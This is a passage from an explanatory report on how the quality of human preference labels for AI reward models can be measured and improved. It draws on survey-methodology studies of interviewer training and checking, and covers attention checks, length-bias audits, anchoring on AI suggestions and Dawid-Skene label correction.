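One of their five predictions concerns the labelers. The longer people have been exposed to distressing content, the more they should prefer unconditionally validating answers. The other four concern the trained models:

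- The emotional style should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and weakest in factual requests.
- Models whose labelers worked under different conditions should differ most on traumatic topics.
- Affected models should offer more validation relative to practical advice.
- On borderline requests, such as those that mention suicidal thoughts, affected models should more often engage supportively and less often give a standard refusal.

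No direct evidence from preference labeling supports the hypothesis. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling. It doesn't establish that the same people also compare answers, or that strain changes their choices when they do. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this and present their work as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Their planned pilot compares three training stages of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, to see whether their measures of emotional style work, but it can't show what caused any difference between the stages.

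The predictions about models are weak tests of the cause. The paper's rival explanation is a general increase in warmth that affects all topics about equally. But a model would also be warmer on some topics than others if a company deliberately trained it to comfort grieving users and answer factual questions plainly. The predicted direction is uncertain too, since a tired or distressed labeler might just as well prefer a short, blunt answer that takes less time to read.

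The prediction about labelers is more informative, but testing it requires companies' internal records. A company could include emotional conversations among its anchors and assign ordinary work at random, so that some labelers see more distressing material than others by chance. It could then compare their choices on the same anchors without deliberately exposing anyone to extra distress. Detecting a shift from 50% to 53% with 80% probability would take about 4,400 independent labels in each group, and more if labelers differ in their general preferences. Stable choices, after adjusting for changes in topic, model version and guidelines, would count against the hypothesis.

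## Selecting, training and supervising labelers

Before collecting labels, a company decides whom to hire as labelers, how to train them and how closely to supervise them. Survey organizations make the same decisions about interviewers and have run experiments to test some of these choices. These experiments usually measure whether interviewers followed the rules, which is easier to check than whether the answers they recorded were right.

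### What training changes

In the best-known experiments on training, from the 1980s, Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione randomly assigned new interviewers to training lasting from less than a day to ten days. They also varied supervision, and the strictest form included reviewing taped interviews. An early paper on this work appears in the National Center for Health Services Research's *Health Survey Research Methods* (1984).

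*The Application of Evidence-Based Methods in Survey Methodology* (Daikeler, 2019) combines these results with those of other experiments. It covers 66 comparisons, from 19 publications, between interviewers with more training and interviewers with little or none.

| Outcome | Average change with training (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People who agree to take part | +5 | 0 to 11 |
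| Questions left without an answer | −4 | −7 to −2 |
| Questions administered correctly | +40 | 6 to 75 |
| Questions read out correctly | +29 | 10 to 47 |
| Unclear answers followed up correctly | +16 | 6 to 25 |
| Answers recorded correctly | +7 | 1 to 12 |

The 40-point figure averages only four comparisons, which range from 7 to 78. The last three rows rest entirely on Fowler and Mangione's interviewers, so they amount to one research project. Daikeler also found signs that experiments with significant results were more likely to be published, which would make training look more effective than it is.

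Practice seems to matter. Training interviewers to avoid refusals raised response rates by 13 points on average when it included practice and feedback sessions, and lowered them by 11 when it didn't. But this comparison is between different experiments, which also differed in other ways.

Daikeler set out to learn whether training weakens interviewers' effects on answers, but all six outcomes concern participation or procedure. None measures how much results vary between interviewers or whether the recorded answers are true. An interviewer can read every word correctly and still record a wrong answer, as happened in the standardized interviews about floor lamps. Ackermann-Piek, Silber and colleagues (2020), in *Interviewer Training Guidelines of Multinational Survey Programs*, describe the findings on training as mixed. They cite the survey researcher Robert Groves, who judged in 2005 that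 the literature had not settled whether training reduces measurement error.

For labelers, the equivalent outcomes would be how often they open the source document before judging a summary, or how often they use the tie option as the guideline says. Training labelers to follow a procedure will reduce a bias if the procedure addresses that bias. For example, a labeler who learns to compare each draft email with the user's message will catch more invented promises, but this training won't reduce a preference for long answers.

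### Differences that remain after training

Interviewers with similar training can still produce different results. *Bounding Interviewer Effects* (Dillon, Karlan and Udry, 2026) used nine household surveys from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization that standardizes its data collection. The organization normally sends a second interviewer to a random 10% of households to repeat a few questions whose answers shouldn't change within weeks, such as household size.

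Some interviewers consistently recorded higher or lower values than the second interviewers did, even though the organization trained and supervised them in similar ways. The size of the difference also depended on the true value. These patterns wouldn't appear if interviewers made only random mistakes.

Part of this evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treats the second interview as the truth. Random mistakes in the second interview would by themselves make the difference between the two interviews depend on the value recorded in the second. For example, if a typing error in the second interview turns a family of five into a family of seven, the first interviewer appears to have undercounted a large family. The consistent differences between interviewers are harder to explain with such mistakes.

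Dillon and colleagues did not compare trained interviewers with untrained ones, so training may have reduced the differences without removing them. Their method also can't detect a mistake that the training taught everyone.

Giving labelers instructions does not guarantee that they will follow them. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), students read restaurant reviews and recorded the opinion expressed about food, service, ambience, price or the restaurant in general. They had written guidelines and an instructional video, but two of them still labeled every category in every sentence. When a sentence mentioned only food and service, they marked ambience and price "neutral" instead of leaving them blank as instructed.

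Three students labeled each batch of 200 sentences, and the researchers used the majority label. This protects the data when one student misreads the guideline, but two who make the same mistake outvote the third. A short test after the video, using a few sentences for which most categories should be left blank, would probably have caught the error before the main work began. Donhauser and colleagues kept the faulty labels because they wanted to study what different groups of labelers produce, including their mistakes.

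### Which habits should supervisors look for?

Supervisors can't watch everything, so they need to know which of the interviewers' habits affect the data. Wuyts and Loosveldt (2022), in *Observing interviewer performance in slices or by traces*, studied this with 124 Dutch-speaking interviewers in Belgium, who worked on two rounds of the European Social Survey. Each interviewer had to record an early interview. Supervisors checked it against 29 rules, such as reading questions completely and not suggesting answers, and found that interviewers broke about four on average.

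The researchers then took 61 survey questions on which interviewers' results differed noticeably. For each question, they calculated how far each interviewer's average answer was above or below the overall average, after adjusting for respondents' age, gender, education and place of residence. This distance is the interviewer's contribution to interviewer variance. An interviewer who broke ten more rules contributed only about 0.16 standard deviations more.

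Interviewers contributed more if they failed to stay neutral (for example, by steering respondents toward an answer), read too fast or too slowly, or gave respondents too little time. Those who misread questions contributed no more than those who read them correctly. Wuyts and Loosveldt mention earlier studies that compared answers with official records and also found that misreading had little to do with accuracy.

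Training improved reading by 29 points but the handling of unclear answers by only 16, even though the second skill seems to matter more. A labeling company could likewise improve the less important skills most if it trained and tested people mainly on the steps that are easiest to check, such as filling in every field.

Software records also showed that interviewers who sped up as the interview went on contributed more, though those who worked fast throughout contributed no more than slow ones. Speeding up by three standard deviations was associated with a contribution about 0.32 standard deviations higher. Four interviews per interviewer were enough to detect this pattern. A labeling platform already records how long each judgment takes, so a supervisor could first check the work of people who speed up during a session.

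Even so, these signs are too weak to justify dismissing anyone. Consistent differences between interviewers accounted for 5.8% of the variation in contributions, and the two speed measures reduced that only to 5.3%. No interviewer stood far from the average on every question. An interviewer could influence answers about loyalty to friends without affecting answers about politics. A labeler may likewise strongly prefer confident answers but have no preference for long ones, and a single quality score per person would miss such differences.

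The study was observational, so it doesn't show that greater neutrality would have reduced the differences. Interviewers who steer respondents may differ from their colleagues in other ways. The link could also be stronger than it appears, because supervisors gave each interviewer written feedback on the recording and removed those whose technique seemed likely to damage the data. If the feedback helped, some of the worst habits in the recordings would have disappeared from later interviews.

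Recording may discourage shortcuts. One study in *Essays on deliberate errors in surveys* (Olbrich, 2024) examined a German panel survey that began audio-recording interviews with respondents who consented. It used time records to find sections that interviewers had completed implausibly fast, at more than four words per second. Recording substantially reduced these likely deliberate errors. This is more encouraging than Taplin and Reid's result, in which observers did no better when they expected spot checks, but shortcuts are easier to stop than lapses in judgment. For example, a labeler who knows that the software logs whether they opened the source document may open it every time and still prefer the longer answer.

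### Choosing labelers who agree with the researchers

Hiring by personal characteristics helps little. In another of Olbrich's studies, of an annual economic survey in ten European countries, respondents' performance on financial literacy questions differed enormously between interviewers. Accounting for interviewers' age, gender and experience barely reduced these differences. Dillon and colleagues, however, found that interviewers in their thirties and forties collected more reliable data than others, and that in telephone surveys women collected more reliable data than men. Neither result comes from an experiment on hiring, and an average difference between groups is a poor guide to how a particular applicant will perform.

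Companies can instead test applicants on the work itself. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first labeled some material themselves. Applicants then flagged sensitive content, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate requests. The researchers preferred applicants whose written answers they rated highly and whose flags and rankings matched their own, with a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. They also asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

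Such a test removes people who are careless or who misunderstand the task, but it also favors people who share the researchers' tastes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of a test's 100 comparisons and the shorter one is better in the other 30, but the researchers like long answers, so their answer key picks the longer one every time.

| Applicant | Random mistakes | Agreement with the key | Correct choices |
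|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by quality | 10% | 66% | 90% |
| Always prefers the longer answer | 10% | 90% | 66% |
| Always prefers the longer answer, and is careless | 20% | 80% | 62% |

With a cutoff of 75%, the company rejects the best applicant and hires the other two. The test would then look successful by the usual statistics. If careful applicants of the first two types are equally common, two people picked at random agree on about 72% of comparisons, and their choices are correct 78% of the time. If the company hires only the second type, agreement rises to 82% and accuracy falls to 66%, because the whole team now shares the researchers' bias.

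This is hardest to avoid for sensitive content, where researchers and applicants may disagree for good reasons. An applicant who belongs to a group that a message insults may lose points for noticing something the researchers missed.

Screening labelers doesn't always raise agreement. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and used them only to evaluate the finished models. These labelers agreed with each other about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. This gives no sign that the test improved agreement, but the comparison wasn't randomized, so it doesn't show that the test lowered agreement. Both groups preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's at similar rates. This suggests the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of the labelers who trained it, though people from the same vendors may share many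 leanings.

Short tests also measure applicants poorly. An applicant who agrees with the answer key 65% of the time in the long run will score at least 15 out of 20 (75%) about a quarter of the time. With 100 comparisons, the same person would reach 75% only about 2% of the time.

A company can reduce the risk by basing the answer key, where possible, on facts from outside the research team, such as those in the source document for a summary. For matters of taste, it could have several people with different backgrounds write the key independently and drop the comparisons on which they disagree. It can then use the remaining comparisons to test applicants for carelessness without rejecting anyone for an opinion.

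### Gold items and attention checks

A test at the start doesn't show how people work later, so many projects mix in gold items, which are items whose answers staff fixed in advance, with the ordinary work. Like hiring tests, gold items depend on the quality of those answers. If the staff who write them overlook confidently stated errors, labelers who catch such errors will fail those items.

The mix of gold items also matters. Suppose a project has 20 gold comparisons and the longer answer is right in 16 of them. A labeler who always picks the longer answer scores 80% and probably passes. If the longer answer is right in only 10, the same labeler scores 50%. The project can also balance the set for other features that staff suspect are swaying labelers, such as confidence, lists and agreement with the user. Gold items tend to be easy, because staff want answers that nobody can dispute, so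 a high score is better evidence of attention than of judgment in close cases.

An attention check is even simpler. It gives people a specific instruction to find out whether they are reading. Olbrich tested two versions in an online survey of Americans aged 16 to 25, using 3,523 people who answered on smartphones. In the middle of a list of questions, one group read an instruction to choose "very much" on a five-point scale, and another read one to leave the line blank. In the first group 46.0% failed, and in the second 62.8% did.

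People who click at random will choose "very much" one time in five, but they rarely leave a line blank. If 62.8% of both groups weren't reading, about 12.6% would have passed the first check by luck. The actual gap between the two pass rates was 16.8 percentage points, so nearly a third of those who passed the first check would have failed the second.

People who failed the first instruction and people who failed the second both spent a median of 8 seconds on the screen. If the second instruction had simply been more confusing, those who failed it should have spent longer. People who passed took 18 seconds with the first instruction and 23 with the second.

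Luck matters even more with two options. Someone who clicks at random will, on average, answer half of the gold comparisons correctly. If a project requires 8 correct answers out of 10, about 5% of random clickers will pass, and about 16% will if they get three attempts.

Time limits may catch fewer people than companies expect. A common survey industry rule flags anyone who finishes in less than a third of the median time. In an earlier survey of the same age group, it flagged 11 of 13,758 people. Olbrich instead grouped people by how their speed on each screen compared with everyone else's, and put about half of them in groups that probably weren't paying attention. The exact dividing line is a judgment call, but people in these groups were several times as likely as most others to give the same answer to every question in a long list, even when the questions contradicted each other.

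Asking people to promise thoughtful answers didn't help in the later survey. Half of them had to tick a box making the promise, and 44.0% of that half failed an attention check, compared with 42.1% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Most spent less than four seconds on the promise, which takes about seven seconds to read. Earlier experiments found some benefit, so a promise may work better with other people. Paid labelers may also behave differently from teenagers filling in a survey, because they want to keep their jobs.

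### Does removing careless people reduce bias?

Labelers who click at random can bias an estimated rate, even though random clicking is usually classed as random error. Suppose 5% of a model's outputs are harmful, and 10% of the labels come from people who flag half of what they see at random. If the other labels are correct, the project will flag 9.5% of outputs, almost twice the true rate, and collecting more labels from the same pool won't correct this. If attention checks remove the random clickers, the bias disappears. Random clicking does less harm in paired comparisons where the answers' positions are randomized, because it only pulls the better answer's share of wins toward 50%.

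Such effects can be large. In the survey, 76.0% of people in the groups that seemed attentive were at least moderately sure that climate change is happening, compared with 32.2% in the fastest group. Leaving out everyone who seemed inattentive widened the estimated gap in belief between Democrats and Republicans from 27 to 38 percentage points and narrowed the gap between women and men from 9 to 3. Carelessness can therefore hide a real difference, or create a false one if one group pays less attention than another. Before a company concludes that experts and crowdworkers have different values, it should check whether they were equally attentive.

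Removing people who fail attention checks is risky because they may differ from those who pass in more than attention. Olbrich describes research by Anduiza and Galais, who found that leaving these people out could make survey averages less accurate while substantially reducing their standard errors, which makes the averages look more precise. A labeling project would have this problem if, for example, people who read English as a second language failed more often. The remaining labelers would be more consistent, but the project would have lost the people most likely to notice that an answer is hard to understand.

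Attention checks don't touch a bias that careful people share, such as the tendency to miss errors in confidently written answers.

### Pay and feedback

Higher pay can keep experienced people on a project, but it may not improve each judgment. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts varied what online workers earned for sorting images and solving word puzzles. Better-paid workers did more tasks but weren't more accurate. Those tasks had correct answers and required little specialist knowledge, so the result may not extend to an expert who needs an hour to check a legal argument. A company can't expect that expert to spend the full hour if it pays for only ten minutes.

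What the company rewards probably matters more than the size of the reward. Suppose a labeler can see that the shorter answer is better but expects 60% of colleagues to choose the longer one. A bonus for matching the majority gives this labeler a reason to choose the longer answer too. The bonus raises agreement among labelers, but it also strengthens whatever bias the majority already has. A bonus for correct answers on gold items avoids this problem when the gold answers come from outside evidence.

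Similarly, feedback can lead labelers to adopt a checker's standard whether or not it is right, as the observers did when they adjusted their coding to match whichever assessor was checking them. Feedback that shows the evidence, such as the sentence in the user's email that an answer contradicts, gives labelers something they can check, whereas "Most people chose B" only tells them which answer to match.

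### Instructions aimed at one bias

General training and checks don't reduce a bias that labelers share unless someone has identified that bias and designed a control for it. Two experiments from 2019 tested controls of this kind.

Labelers tend to call tweets in African American English offensive more often than other tweets. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues randomly assigned online workers to see a tweet alone, with information about its likely dialect, or with information about its author's likely race. Workers who received either kind of information were significantly less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive.

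The experiment measured a change in the average judgment, so it could detect an effect on a bias that most workers share. It doesn't establish how many of the remaining labels were right. Some workers may have understood the language better once they knew the dialect, and others may have wanted to avoid appearing prejudiced, even when a tweet really was abusive. A comparison with the judgments of people who speak the dialect would help separate these explanations.

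In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju asked workers to judge whether statements on controversial topics were neutral or opinionated. Workers with strong views tended to let those views affect their judgments. The researchers tried several remedies, including reminding workers of this risk and asking them to answer as other people would, and concluded that such measures can reduce the bias.

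Whether that also corrects the final labels depends on the mix of opinions among the workers. If half lean one way and half the other, their biases roughly cancel when many of them vote, and a successful reminder mainly reduces the differences between them. If 90% lean the same way, the reminder also moves the average. A company therefore needs to know its labelers' mix of opinions to tell what a reminder has achieved.

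Neither experiment used preference labels. The driving-game study by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues comes closer, but it taught people a specific meaning of "better" and didn't try to remove a bias. Skywork's test of its written protocol didn't target a particular bias either.

A company could test directly whether an instruction against length bias works. It would need comparisons in which outside evidence shows which answer is better, including some where the shorter answer is better and some where the longer one is. Pairs where the longer answer is better are needed because labelers may overreact to the instruction. Suppose that without it they choose correctly in 90% of pairs where the longer answer is better and 50% of pairs where the shorter one is, and that with it these figures become 75% and 70%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 5, but if the longer answer is better in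 80% of the company's data, overall accuracy falls from 82% to 74%.

The company would then randomly assign labelers to the ordinary guideline or to the one with the new instruction. It would need about 800 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 43% to 50% in the share of correct choices among pairs where the shorter answer is better. If each labeler judges 25 such pairs and the intraclass correlation is 0.04, the design effect roughly doubles the number of judgments required, so it would need about 62 labelers in each group.

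In the 1980s, the National Center for Health Services Research volume recommended centralized telephone centers for studying interviewer effects, because researchers there could control training, monitoring and the assignment of cases. Labeling platforms offer the same control, so a company can run a trial to test labeler effects as part of its ordinary work. The hard part is finding enough comparisons whose correct answers don't come from the labelers or their trainers.

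## Checking finished labels

A company that already has its labels can pay someone to check them. In dependent checking, the checker sees the first label and decides whether to change it. In blind re-labeling, the checker labels the item without seeing the first label. Blind re-labeling costs more because the checker has to do the whole job again, but dependent checkers miss many errors.

### Checkers who see the first label

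Much of the evidence comes from national statistics offices, where coders turn written answers such as "I repair ship engines" into numbers from a list of occupations or industries. Lyberg (1986) writes in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that error rates of 10–20% were not uncommon for such items.

For Sweden's 1965 census, a second coder reviewed the first coder's work and changed any code that looked wrong. To find out how well this had worked, three especially skilled coders later recoded a sample of forms independently. The code that at least two of them chose counted as correct, and an expert decided when all three differed. These are the results for two items in one part of the sample:

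| Item | Codes compared | Wrong before checking | Wrong after checking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 1,147 | 19 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 548 | 80 | 53 | 34% |

Lyberg thinks the method probably understated the checkers' accuracy, because some codes counted as wrong matched the choice of one of the three skilled coders. Even so, the office's rule of thumb was that a dependent check leaves half of all errors uncorrected.

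American results were similar. *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* (Harris) describes studies at the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics in which dependent checkers accepted up to 70% of wrong codes. They did better on simple items, such as age and sex, than on items that required judgment. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments in which checkers missed at least half of coding errors, and people updating a list of housing units added only 81% of the missing ones.

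Dependent checking still improves the data, since Harris found that checkers almost never replaced a right code with a wrong one. It is much less useful for measuring quality. In an example by Harris, a checker examines 90 codes from a batch and accepts the batch if they find at most 7 errors. If 14% of the codes are wrong, a perfect checker accepts the batch about 5% of the time, and a checker who misses half the errors accepts it 71% of the time. A company that buys labels weekly could easily approve bad batches this way.

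Lyberg also questions the usual practice of having the best coders check the others' work. Suppose weaker coders make mistakes on 20% of items and stronger ones on 10%, and both catch half the errors in the work they check. If the stronger coders check the weaker ones' work, 10% of the codes remain wrong. If they swap roles, only 5% do. Even if the weaker coders caught nothing, 10% would remain wrong, the same as in the usual arrangement, provided they didn't change any correct codes to wrong ones. Lyberg reports that managers resisted the idea.

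### Blind re-labeling

Hiding the first label was awkward on paper because clerks had to cover codes, copy forms or use separate sheets, but labeling software can hide it easily. To save money, a project can bring in a third person only when the first two disagree, as the American and Swedish censuses did in 1970.

When the rules are clear, agreement between independent coders can be good evidence that a label is correct. In a study of cause-of-death coding described by Harris, a code was correct 98.5% of the time when three coders independently chose it, but slightly less than 80% of the time when only two did. Almost every medical description in that study had a single correct code. Many preference comparisons have no single correct answer, so a majority vote on them is weaker evidence.

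People who work separately can also make the same mistake. Lyberg describes a rule that assigns code 111 to one diagnosis and a later instruction that changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis is also listed. If two coders stop at the first rule, they will outvote a third who reads on, and the third will be charged with an error despite being correct. American health officials tested whether weaker coders generally harmed better ones in this way and concluded that they did not, though Lyberg thinks it must happen occasionally.

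Even when a question has a single right answer, you can't tell from a disagreement alone which label is wrong. Treating every change between two passes as meaningful can also be very misleading. In an early Swedish labor survey, only 40% of apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and coding errors produced the rest.

### Correcting an AI's suggestion

Some labeling projects show people an AI's answer and ask them to confirm or correct it. This is dependent checking with an AI as the first labeler. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the earlier survey work to this situation. That work suggests that checkers accept errors because they want to save effort, rely on quick rules, trust a source they like and expect a system's output to follow some logic.

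In the experiment, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. On a typical screen, workers saw a company's emissions for a certain year "according to the AI" and judged whether the number was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted errors in some. Each worker saw ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect, and the researchers scored workers only on the other seven, four of which were incorrect.

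People caught some types of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or emissions category. When they had to apply the written rules to see that a number was wrong, they caught only 31%.

The researchers also randomly varied the conditions of the task:

- Some people had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and a regression found no difference in accuracy.
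- Seeing three right or three wrong suggestions at the start made no meaningful difference.
- A bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't improve accuracy.

People who had expressed more favorable attitudes toward AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors. This link is less certain than the experimental results because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random and fewer than half the participants had taken the survey.

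An accuracy of 66–68% is also only 9–11 percentage points above the 57% that someone would have scored by rejecting all seven suggestions. But every participant saw suggestions, so Beck and colleagues couldn't determine how many mistakes the suggestions caused. People might have misapplied the rules just as often without them.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include a group without suggestions. They recruited 410 online workers to label quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. In the main test, five people labeled each of 200 New York quotes about health and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes. Some saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. A label counted as the group's decision if at least three of the five chose it.

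| Result | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the group's labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labeled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because people's labels had moved toward them. "Basing decisions on data" went from the least common personal reason for getting vaccinated to the joint second most common. People also took longer with the suggestions, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

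The usual quality checks would have missed the change. People failed 11.6% of the simple comprehension questions, with no significant difference between groups. Agreement rose because everyone was seeing the same suggestions, so any mistake in those suggestions can become a bias that most of the labelers share.

The experiment can't show which set of labels is better. The themes were open to interpretation, and unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, so GPT-4 may sometimes have been right. Neither experiment used preference labels, but a company that shows labelers an AI judge's choice could measure the effect on its own data by hiding the suggestion on a random 10% of comparisons and comparing those labels with the rest.

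### Other ways to check labels

A project can measure how much its checkers miss by planting labels that it knows are wrong. If checkers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and change 6% of the ordinary labels, the real error rate is probably about 6% / 0.60 = 10%. But this works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. Suppose checkers catch 82% of swapped digits but only 31% of misapplied rules. If the project plants swapped digits, the real errors are misapplied rules, and checkers change 6% of the ordinary labels, the project will estimate an error rate of 7%, although the true rate is about 19%.

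Survey organizations also recontact some respondents, which can expose invented interviews and badly recorded answers. The closest equivalent in labeling is to ask the person who wrote the request. That person knows the facts of their own case but is a less reliable judge of whether an answer should have agreed with them.

Timing data can reveal people who answered too quickly to have read the material, but not mistakes by those who did read it. In the emissions experiment, people spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether or not they judged the suggestion correctly.

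Experts can settle disputes over labels, but they make mistakes too. Expert coders decided which codes were right for the 1970 Swedish census, but when five of them coded the same material twice, they often contradicted themselves. Lyberg concludes that nobody is always right in complex coding. Experts should therefore work without seeing the earlier labels, and more than one should judge each difficult case.

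Auditors can also record the cause of each error. In a Swedish labor survey, coders alone caused only about 24% of the errors in industry codes. Most of the others came from the list of codes or the aids for using it, so retraining coders would not have fixed the main problem.

### Finding a bias that everyone shares

Blind re-labeling can't reveal a bias that both labelers share. Experts can miss it too if they share the labelers' taste and have no additional evidence.

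A project can get around this by checking labels against something other than the labelers' opinions, such as a source document. It can also change only the feature it suspects of biasing the labels. Researchers study housing discrimination this way, by sending two people with equal qualifications but different races to the same agent. If the agent consistently treats them differently, qualifications can't explain it. A labeling project can similarly write two versions of an answer that differ only in length. It doesn't need to know how good the answer is, because both versions are equally good.

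### An audit of 50,000 labels

Suppose a company has 50,000 labels that record which of two summaries is more faithful to a source document. It suspects that labelers favor longer summaries. The audit has three steps:

1. Draw 400 labels at random and have new labelers judge the same comparisons under the same guideline, without seeing the first labels.
2. Have someone compare the summaries closely with the documents in every case where the two labels disagree, and in a random 100 of the cases where they agree. This person shouldn't know who chose what.
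3. Write longer versions of 200 summaries that use more words to make the same points. A second person confirms that no facts have been added or lost. Forty labelers then each choose between the two versions of five summaries, mixed in with their ordinary work and with the sides randomized.

Suppose the new labels match the old ones in 300 cases and differ in 100. The documents show that the first label was wrong in 52 of the 100 disagreements and in 9 of the 100 agreements checked. The estimated number of errors in the sample is 52 + 0.09 × 300 = 79, or about 20% of the 400 labels. The standard error is

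√(0.1975 × 0.8025 / 400 + 0.75² × 0.09 × 0.91 × (1/100 − 1/300)) = 2.7 percentage points

The first term comes from sampling 400 labels, and the second from checking only a third of the agreements. The 95% interval is about 15–25%.

If the company had checked only the disagreements, it would have found an error rate of 13%, with an interval of 10–16%. This estimate leaves out every case where both people were wrong, even though its interval looks more precise. A dependent checker who missed half the errors would have reported about 10%.

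Suppose labelers choose the longer version in 124 of 200 matched-pair comparisons, or 62%, with an interval of about 55–69%. Since the two versions are equally faithful, the company can conclude that its labelers favor extra words for their own sake. This amount of padding raises a response's score by about 0.5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. Dividing the work among 40 people kept the interval narrow. If four people had judged 50 pairs each, with an intraclass correlation of 0.04, it would have been about 50–74%.

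The company can't use the matched pairs to estimate how many of its 50,000 labels are wrong because of length, since ordinary summaries may differ in length by less than the test versions. The sample of 400 can help. Suppose the longer summary is more faithful in half of those comparisons, and the first labels are wrong in about 12% of that half and 27% of the other half. A rough interval for the difference is 5–26 percentage points. Together with the matched pairs, this would be good evidence that the preference for length is causing labeling errors, although shorter summaries might also be harder to judge for some other reason.

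A result close to 50% in the matched pairs wouldn't rule out a small bias. With 200 pairs, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 60%, but it would need about 2,200 pairs to detect a rate of 53% as reliably. Labelers may also recognize two nearly identical summaries as a test. The company could instead show the short version to some labelers and the long version to others, each alongside a different summary, though this usually takes more labels.

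### Does checking improve reward models?

Checking old data and adding more data could each improve a company's reward model, and the tests behind Skywork-Reward-V2 help separate the two effects. Using an early collection of 16 million preference pairs, Liu and colleagues found that adding checked pairs improved on their starting model, but training on another 12 million unchecked pairs didn't.

A smaller test compared ways of choosing additional pairs from the same unchecked source. Filtering the pairs with AI judges raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Filtering with human labelers gave a score 2.3 points above the starting model's. The filtered sets were smaller than the unfiltered one, so having more data can't explain the gain. Showing the AI judges similar examples that people had already labeled improved the results by 0.9 points over using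 the judges alone.

Skywork's test of its written protocol suggests that a second opinion helps much more when the person giving it has clear guidance and can look things up.

Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels that their checks had rejected, instead of discarding those pairs. This improved the reward model at every stage. In the final version, adding pairs with reversed labels to the 26 million already selected raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Adding unchecked pairs had achieved almost nothing, so the gain probably depended on the corrections and not only on the extra data.

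Large-scale filtering can also spread the checkers' own biases. In the later stage, the researchers kept many pairs only if the original label agreed with a reward model trained on human-checked data. If the people who checked that data had favored long answers, the filter would have tended to keep pairs in which the longer answer won.

The final models show no obvious problem of this kind. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more appealing style, the main 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. The newer model also had far more training data, so checking may account for only part of the improvement.

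## Correcting labels with statistical models

Checking labels by hand is expensive because someone has to look at each one. Statistical models can correct a company's existing labels more cheaply. They use the pattern of agreement between labelers to estimate how each labeler errs, then adjust the labels to account for those errors.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The best-known method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the correct entries. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the model in terms of error tables. Each labeler has one, which gives the chance of recording each label for each possible true answer. The model estimates these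 tables as follows:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each labeler's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

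(share of items whose true label is k) × (chance that labeler 1 would record what they did if k were true) × (the same for labeler 2) × …

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same 100 comparisons. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Cleo are right 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The company doesn't know any of this. It sees that all three agree on 45 comparisons, that Ana disagrees with the other two on 13, and that Ben and Cleo are each the odd one out on 21.

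If the majority is always right, Ana's accuracy is 87% and the others' is 79%. With these figures, the chance that Ana is right when she disagrees with both colleagues is

0.87 × 0.21² / (0.87 × 0.21² + 0.13 × 0.79²) = 32%

The model therefore counts each of those 13 comparisons as 32% Ana's answer and 68% the others', and recalculates everyone's accuracy.

| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's | Chance that Ana is right when alone |
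|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 2 | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| 4 | 86% | 72% | 47% |
| 7 | 87% | 71% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 62% |

The final estimates are correct. The model rates Ana as more accurate because Ben and Cleo each agree with her on 66 comparisons but with each other on only 58. It now uses Ana's label even when Ben and Cleo both disagree with her, which raises the share of correct labels from 87% to 90%.

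The gain from using a statistical model depends on how much labelers differ in accuracy. In a simulation for *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), two of 12 labelers were wrong more often than right. With three labels per item, the Dawid-Skene model scored 0.882 and majority vote scored 0.812. When mediocre labelers replaced the two bad ones, the model scored 0.887 and majority vote scored 0.854.

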